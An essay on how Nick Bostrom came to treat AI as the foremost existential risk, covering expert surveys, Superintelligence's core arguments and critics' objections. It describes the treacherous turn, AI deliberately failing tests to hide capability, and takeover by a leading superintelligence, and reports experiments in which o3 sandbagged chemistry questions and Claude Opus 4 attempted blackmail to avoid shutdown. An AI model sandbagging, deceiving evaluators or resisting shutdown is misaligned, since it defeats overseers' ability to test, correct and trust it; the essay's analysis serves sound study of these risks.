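Suppose an analysis puts a risk at one in a billion. There is a one in 1,000 chance that the analysis has a serious flaw, and if it does, the risk is one in 100. The possibility of a flaw then adds a risk of one in 100,000, which is 10,000 times the original estimate. By the same reasoning, the Asilomar panel's scepticism would not have been enough to dismiss the danger from AI. But the argument applies to any poorly understood risk, including nanotechnology, so it gives no reason to rank AI above the others.

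Eric Drexler, who founded the field of nanotechnology, joined FHI in 2011 and became its leading expert on the subject just as Bostrom's book was moving away from it. He brought experience in "exploratory engineering", which means working out what physically possible machines could do before anyone can build them. Bostrom already had a draft on superintelligence by January 2011, so Drexler probably didn't cause the shift by persuading him to worry less about nanotechnology.

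Robin Hanson, an economist and FHI research associate, was a more sceptical influence. He doubted that a single AI could quickly overtake the rest of the world, and in 2008 he debated this with Yudkowsky on *Overcoming Bias*, a group blog that FHI had helped to start in 2006.

### When researchers expected human-level AI

At the January 2011 conference, Sandberg and Bostrom also asked when machines would be able to replace humans in virtually all cognitive tasks. They received 35 responses, a response rate of about 41%. The median respondent gave a 10% chance by 2028, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2150. Many respondents gave substantial probability to both an extremely good and an extremely bad outcome, so the spread across outcomes did not simply come from a split between optimists and pessimists. Sandberg and Bostrom warned that the respondents were a small, self-selected group.

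Bostrom then ran a larger poll with Vincent Müller, a philosopher at FHI, in 2012 and 2013. They approached people at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI, people at two meetings on artificial general intelligence in Oxford, members of the Greek AI association and the 100 most-cited AI researchers. Of 549 people, 170 replied, a response rate of 31%. Bostrom, in *The Road Ahead*, gave these median dates for human-level machine intelligence:

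| Group | 10% chance | 50% chance | 90% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophy and theory of AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2080 |
| Artificial general intelligence | 2022 | 2040 | 2065 |
| Greek AI association | 2020 | 2050 | 2093 |
| 100 most-cited researchers | 2024 | 2050 | 2070 |
| All groups | 2022 | 2040 | 2075 |

People who attend meetings on general AI may be more likely than other researchers to think it is near, and they gave the earliest median year for a 50% chance of it. The most-cited researchers are a useful check because Müller and Bostrom did not find them through such a meeting, and their median was only ten years later. Bostrom drew a modest conclusion from the results, telling Khatchadourian that it was not ridiculous to take seriously the possibility of human-level AI within the lifetime of people now alive.

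The poll cannot have led Bostrom to switch to a book on AI, since he and Müller ran it after he had written the first manuscript. The dates in both surveys were also no earlier than those he had considered plausible in 1998, when he outlined a case for superintelligence by about 2033. The surveys are therefore not evidence that he turned to AI because he had come to expect it sooner.

### The public lists of 2012 and 2013

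In March 2012 Andersen interviewed Bostrom for *The Atlantic*. In the part reprinted in io9's *Are we underestimating the risk of human extinction?*, Bostrom said the biggest existential risks came from technologies people might develop later this century. His examples were machine intelligence or molecular nanotechnology, which could lead to new weapons systems, and advances in synthetic biology. He did not say which was worst, or mention the danger he had described to the Oxford transhumanists five months earlier, that a machine could harm people while pursuing its own goals.

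*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, published in a journal in 2013, has much the same list. Bostrom named advanced forms of biotechnology, molecular nanotechnology and machine intelligence as significant risks, in that order but without ranking them. He gave no separate figure for AI, but wrote that people who had studied the matter typically put the total existential risk this century at 10–20%, and that the most reasonable figure might be substantially higher or lower.

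The Future of Humanity Institute's *Frequently Asked Questions* names synthetic biology, nanotechnology weapons and machine superintelligence together as the biggest existential risks, followed by less prominent possibilities such as nuclear arms races and the shutdown of a simulation we may be living in. The page mentions that Max Tegmark and others were founding the Future of Life Institute, so this version probably dates from 2013 or 2014, when *Superintelligence* was nearly finished or already out.

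Andersen's February 2013 *Aeon* profile comes closest to singling out AI. After discussing asteroids, supervolcanoes, nuclear war and engineered microbes, Andersen introduced AI as a technology that Bostrom had "been thinking about a lot lately" and explored it at length. But he did not quote Bostrom calling AI the greatest risk.

### Why the lists and the book differ

Caution may have been part of the reason. Bostrom told Khatchadourian that superintelligence had traditionally been a subject for cranks, and that academics avoided it for fear of looking like crackpots. Khatchadourian sensed that Bostrom himself might be afraid to be forthright. But Bostrom had discussed the book with an audience in 2011, and FHI was openly recruiting researchers to study superintelligence. At most, caution might have stopped him from saying that AI was worse than the other risks.

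The audience and purpose of each list probably mattered too. In *The Atlantic*, Andersen asked for some of the more futuristic ways humanity might cause its own extinction, so it was natural to answer with a few examples. In the 2013 paper, Bostrom was arguing that existential risks as a group should take priority, and he didn't need to rank them to do that. This explanation works less well for the FAQ, because anyone answering a question about the biggest risks could easily have said that one stood out.

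There is better evidence from the time that Bostrom was uncertain. He wrote in the 2013 paper that most of the risk over the next century might lie in speculative scenarios whose probabilities nobody could calculate rigorously. The FAQ also says that some of the biggest risks may still be undiscovered. But in 2002 he had offered a rough ranking even though he knew his estimates were subjective.

Sandberg says that FHI tried to work where its extra effort would do the most good, and to leave other worthy topics to other people. Few academics were working on the control problem in 2009, so Bostrom could reasonably have chosen to write a book about AI while still unsure whether it was more likely than an engineered pandemic to end humanity.

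## The case for putting AI first in Superintelligence

In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom argued that building a superintelligence without special precautions could plausibly lead to an existential catastrophe. The book explains at length how such a machine could end up with the wrong goal and the power to act on it. He called the prospect of superintelligence "quite possibly the most important and most daunting challenge humanity has ever faced", but he gave no probability that humanity would fail.

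### Goals and the means to reach them

Two of the book's main claims come from Bostrom's paper *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). One is his earlier idea that intelligence can serve almost any final goal, which the paper named the "orthogonality thesis" and defended in more detail. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends.

Bostrom argued that a very intelligent machine might not discover what is morally right, or might not act on it if it did. He pointed to David Hume's view that beliefs cannot motivate anyone without a desire. If Hume was right, the machine could know all about morality and have no desire to act on it. Even if Hume was wrong, a strong enough desire for something else could override the machine's moral beliefs. The machine might also plan superbly while lacking whatever faculty people need to grasp moral facts.

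Bostrom allowed some exceptions to the orthogonality thesis. A very simple system may not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an intelligent machine that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so it does not show that a bad goal is likely. On that question, Bostrom argued that a goal such as calculating digits of pi would be easier to program than a human-like set of values.

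The paper's other claim is the instrumental convergence thesis, that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had published the underlying idea in 2008. Bostrom discussed five such means and noted exceptions:

| Means | Why it helps with most goals | When an agent might not seek it |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | The agent can keep working towards its goal | A copy or successor would pursue the same goal |
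| Keeping its final goal | Its future self will go on pursuing that goal | Others will only make deals with it if it changes |
| Greater intelligence | It makes better decisions | It can get reliable advice more cheaply |
| Better technology | It gets more out of the same resources | The technology costs more than it is worth to the agent |
| More resources | It can build, calculate and defend more | Rivals already hold the resources, or they cost too much to obtain |

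The last row matters most for humans, because the machine could use the atoms in our bodies and the land, energy and other resources we depend on. A modest goal might not protect us. Suppose a machine has the goal of making exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it might still be slightly unsure of its count and build more instruments and computers to check. This assumes that the machine tries to make success as probable as possible and that checking doesn't interfere with any other goal it has.

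### From human level to world domination

A bad goal does little harm in a weak machine, so Bostrom asked how quickly a machine of human-level intelligence might become far more intelligent than all of humanity combined. He called this period the takeoff. A slow takeoff would last decades or centuries and give governments time to adapt. A moderate one would last months or years, and a fast one minutes, hours or days. In a fast takeoff, people could rely only on preparations they had already made. Bostrom thought a fast or moderate takeoff more likely than a slow one, using a simple formula:

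rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the skilled effort that goes into improving a system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. Bostrom saw several reasons why recalcitrance might be low around human level. The owners could run the system on more computers, and a system that had just learned to read with understanding could work through a huge library within weeks. Optimisation power would probably rise at the same time, because a promising system would attract money and researchers. Eventually the system might contribute more to its own improvement than everyone else combined, a point Bostrom called the crossover.

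In one of his examples, *I* is the machine's intelligence, *c* is a constant amount of outside effort, and recalcitrance is 1/*I*, so the machine gets easier to improve as it gets smarter. While people do all the work, d*I*/d*t* = *cI*. Bostrom set *c* so that intelligence doubles every 18 months. When the machine adds its own effort, the equation becomes

d*I*/d*t* = (*c* + *I*)*I*.

At the crossover, *I* = *c*. The next doubling takes 7.5 months, and intelligence grows a thousandfold in just under 18 months. Under the equation, it becomes infinite at 18 months, but a real machine would reach physical limits first.

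This result depends heavily on the assumption about recalcitrance. If recalcitrance is constant and the machine supplies all the effort, growth is exponential, which may be fast or slow. If recalcitrance rises in proportion to intelligence, it cancels out the machine's growing effort, and intelligence rises at a steady rate, with no explosion. Bostrom meant the example only as an illustration and acknowledged that nobody yet knew how recalcitrance would change around human level.

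He then asked whether one project could gain a "decisive strategic advantage", a lead large enough to achieve complete world domination. He estimated that the second superpower to develop each of six Cold War technologies, including the atomic bomb and the satellite, was between 1 and 60 months behind the first. With gaps like these, the leading project would probably finish a fast takeoff before any rival began one.

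A moderate takeoff could have the same result if it speeds up towards the end. Suppose a machine takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and three more to reach superintelligence, and the leading project is six months ahead of its rival. The leader reaches superintelligence in month 12, three months before its rival reaches the crossover. It could use that time to disable its rivals and take control of the world as a singleton. If the machine controls the project by then, the machine's goals will determine the future.

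### Why the machine might have the wrong goal

The book gives many examples of what Bostrom called "perverse instantiation", in which a machine achieves its stated goal in a way its programmers never intended. A machine told to make people smile might paralyse their faces into permanent smiles, and one told to make them happy might put electrodes in their brains. Either machine would do this even if it knew that nobody wanted it.

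In *Letter from Utopia*, an interview with Fitch, Bostrom said it seemed impossible to list everything we care about, with every trade-off, and get it right on the first try. He still preferred his 2003 idea of having the machine work out what people would want.

Bostrom used a model of a race to help explain why someone might switch on such a machine before solving this problem. In the model, teams divide their effort between speed and safety. If all the teams are equally capable, the one that puts the least effort into safety wins, so each has an incentive to put in none. The danger rises with the number of teams and falls when differences in ability matter more, because a team far ahead can be careful and still win.

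### Why good behaviour might not be reassuring

Bostrom argued that builders could not rely on testing the machine in a confined setting and releasing it only if it behaved well, because a machine with bad goals would also have a reason to behave well until it was released. It might even fail some tests deliberately to hide how capable it was. Once people could no longer stop it, it would act on its real goals, a change Bostrom called the "treacherous turn".

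Passing a test is weaker evidence that a machine is safe if an unsafe machine knows how to pass too. Suppose we think a machine is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and a safe machine passes 99% of the time. If an unsafe machine passes only 20% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the machine is safe from 50% to 83%. But if an unsafe machine knows how to pass and also does so 99% of the time, the probability stays at 50%.

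Experience with weaker machines could also mislead people. Bostrom imagined decades in which smarter self-driving cars have fewer accidents and smarter military robots hit fewer civilians. People would reasonably conclude that smarter machines are safer, and that would be true until a machine was intelligent enough to deceive them.

The philosopher John Danaher objected on his blog, *Philosophical Disquisitions* (2014), that if this reasoning is right, no amount of evidence could rule out a treacherous turn, and a dangerous AI might already exist and be hiding its abilities. His objection is a good reason not to treat the mere possibility of deception as proof of danger. But Bostrom's argument still shows that good behaviour alone is weak evidence that a machine is safe if the machine can recognise a test and has a reason to pass it. Researchers would need other evidence, such as an understanding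 of how the machine reaches its decisions.

Some of this behaviour has since appeared in experiments. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a safety organisation, reported a test in which OpenAI's model o3 read that its developers would not deploy a model that did too well on chemistry questions. o3 then deliberately answered some of the questions incorrectly. The test shows that a model can underperform on purpose to affect what happens to it, though the scenario was artificial and the result does not show that o3 had a lasting hidden goal.

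### How the conclusion depends on the premises

Bostrom's conclusion depends on several premises that could be wrong. If intelligence reliably produced good values, a superintelligence would be safe without special effort. If machines with different goals did not tend to seek resources and power, one whose only goal was to calculate pi might leave people alone. If programmers could easily specify human values, or detect a bad goal through testing, they could avoid the problem or correct it in time.

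The premise about a single leading machine is a little different, because catastrophe could happen even if it were false. In *AI Could Doom The Human Race Within A Century, Oxford Professor Says*, an interview with Miles, Bostrom described a slower transition with many competing AIs. Digital workers could copy themselves until wages fell below what a human needs to live on, and most people who depended on work might die out.

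Bostrom's whole argument can be much less certain than any one of its premises. If, for illustration, it needed five independent premises, each with a 90% chance of being true, the chance that all five hold would be 59%. At 70% each, it would be 17%. These numbers are not estimates of the risk, because the real premises are not independent and there are other routes to catastrophe. But they show why it matters that Bostrom called catastrophe a "plausible default outcome" and not a likely one. Even this assumes an intelligence explosion, which *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"* (Betz, 2017), a map of the book's central argument, describes separately as a serious possibility.

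### Why AI came ahead of other risks

Bostrom still thought a well-designed superintelligence could remove most other existential risks, including asteroids, pandemics and, if it formed a singleton, wars.

Bostrom also still expected a failure to be permanent, so people would have to solve the control problem before anyone built a superintelligence. He told Fitch that nuclear weapons are relatively simple to control and are dangerous mainly because someone might use them deliberately, whereas a superintelligence may not do what its makers want even if their intentions are good.

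In the interview with Miles, Bostrom estimated that perhaps six people worked on the control problem full time, and called it "really the most important task of our time". This is his clearest statement in 2014 that AI deserved the most attention. Miles also reported, in paraphrase, that he considered superintelligence the biggest danger and catastrophe the more likely outcome.

His own statements about probability were more limited. In *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence* (2014), Bostrom said that most final goals an AI might have would lead to humanity's destruction if the AI could fully achieve them. Programmers would not choose a goal at random, so this does not imply that catastrophe is more likely than not. In *Superintelligence*, he wrote that there could be a case for hastening superintelligence "even if superintelligence is the riskiest of all technologies", which leaves open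 whether it is. The evidence that he gave AI the highest priority in 2014 is therefore stronger than the evidence that he thought it the most probable cause of extinction.

### From "as soon as possible" to more time for safety

In 2003 Bostrom wanted superintelligence as soon as possible. *Superintelligence* keeps his argument for developing it before nanotechnology, but by then he thought the order in which the two arrived might matter more than the date. He also gave reasons to expect the AI risk to fall if people waited. Researchers had only recently recognised the control problem, and most of the best ideas about it came from the previous ten years or so. More time could bring better ideas, and perhaps a more cooperative world.

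To weigh this against the dangers of waiting, Bostrom distinguished between "state risks" and "step risks". A state risk, such as an asteroid impact, builds up for as long as we remain in a situation. A step risk comes from a single transition, and preparation can reduce it. He thought current state risks were low enough that a ten-year delay would add little danger, while the extra preparation might make the transition to superintelligence much safer. For the same reason, he tentatively concluded that faster progress in computer hardware was undesirable.

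Bostrom told Miles that a sane and well-coordinated humanity would postpone superintelligence until it knew how to build it safely, then "maybe wait another generation or two" to check for mistakes. But he did not think humanity could pause. In the Oxford Martin School interview, he called the question of whether to stop building AI "somewhat idle", because so many people had reasons to continue. In practice, he recommended speeding up work on the control problem.

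More recently, Bostrom has focused more on how delaying superintelligence could harm people already alive. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) compares developing it to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition, since ageing and disease will kill nearly everyone now living. In many of the paper's models, the best course for these people is to reach advanced AI quickly, then pause briefly before using it fully. This only partly departs from his earlier view. He had already written in 2014 that the interests of existing people favour speed, while counting future generations equally gives more reason for caution.

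### Objections and replies

Robin Hanson, the economist who had debated Yudkowsky in 2008, responded to the book in *I Still Don't Get Foom* (2014). He accepted that machines would eventually surpass people at nearly everything, but doubted that one small project could overtake the world within weeks. He argued that progress usually comes from many small innovations across many organisations, so a project improving on its own would have to outpace everyone else combined.

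Recent experience gives Hanson some support, because large leads have been hard to keep. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on several reasoning tests, about four months after OpenAI released a preview of o1. But Bostrom expected the gap to widen mainly after the crossover, when a machine does most of the work of improving itself, so close competition before then does not settle the question. AI has begun to contribute to its own development. In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, a system that runs on its Gemini models, had found a way to cut those models' training time by 1%.

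Other critics thought superintelligence was too remote to worry about. Khatchadourian reports that Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, called the fear of intelligent machines a "Frankenstein complex". In 2016 Etzioni asked fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence when they expected superintelligence as Bostrom defined it. The 80 who replied included the AI pioneer Edward Feigenbaum. None of them expected it within ten years, 67.5% said it would take more than 25 years, and 25% said it would never happen.

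Bostrom had written that his argument did not depend on an imminent breakthrough. A distant danger can still deserve early work if the solution may take decades. The objection that superintelligence is a matter for later generations is also much weaker than it was in 2015, when, as Khatchadourian wrote, AI could barely guide robots to open doors. In July 2025, experimental systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal, though skill at mathematics is not superintelligence.

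Vincent Müller, who had run the poll of researchers with Bostrom, raised a more philosophical objection with Michael Cannon in *Existential Risk from AI and Orthogonality* (2022). They argued that the case for AI risk uses two different ideas of intelligence. A machine that could take over the world would need general intelligence, which includes the ability to reflect on its goals, while the orthogonality thesis is about skill at achieving whatever goals a machine already has. If general intelligence leads a machine to revise bad goals, the thesis no longer supports the conclusion.

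Bostrom's argument about goal preservation implies that a machine could think carefully about other goals and still reject them. General intelligence therefore need not lead to good values, but the argument does not show which values a particular training method will produce.

Another objection to the instrumental convergence thesis is that real AIs may not pursue goals as consistently as the agents Bostrom imagined. In 2025 Anthropic tested this in a simulated company. Its model Claude Opus 4 read emails revealing that an executive planned to shut it down and was having an affair. In most runs of one version of the test, the model tried to blackmail the executive to prevent the shutdown, and models from other developers often did the same. Anthropic had designed the scenario to leave few other options, so the result is weak evidence of how often this would happen in ordinary use. But it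 shows that a model can seek self-preservation without being told to.

The sociologist Steve Fuller, in an essay for the transhumanist organisation IEET, accused Bostrom of treating risk only as a threat and underestimating people's ability to adapt. Fuller thought a disaster that killed many people was much more likely than one that killed everyone, and that survivors might build something better. He also expected humans and machines to merge, which would make the contest between them less clear-cut. His objection is reasonable if the transition is slow. But people would have little time to adapt in a fast takeoff, and extinction would leave no survivors to rebuild.
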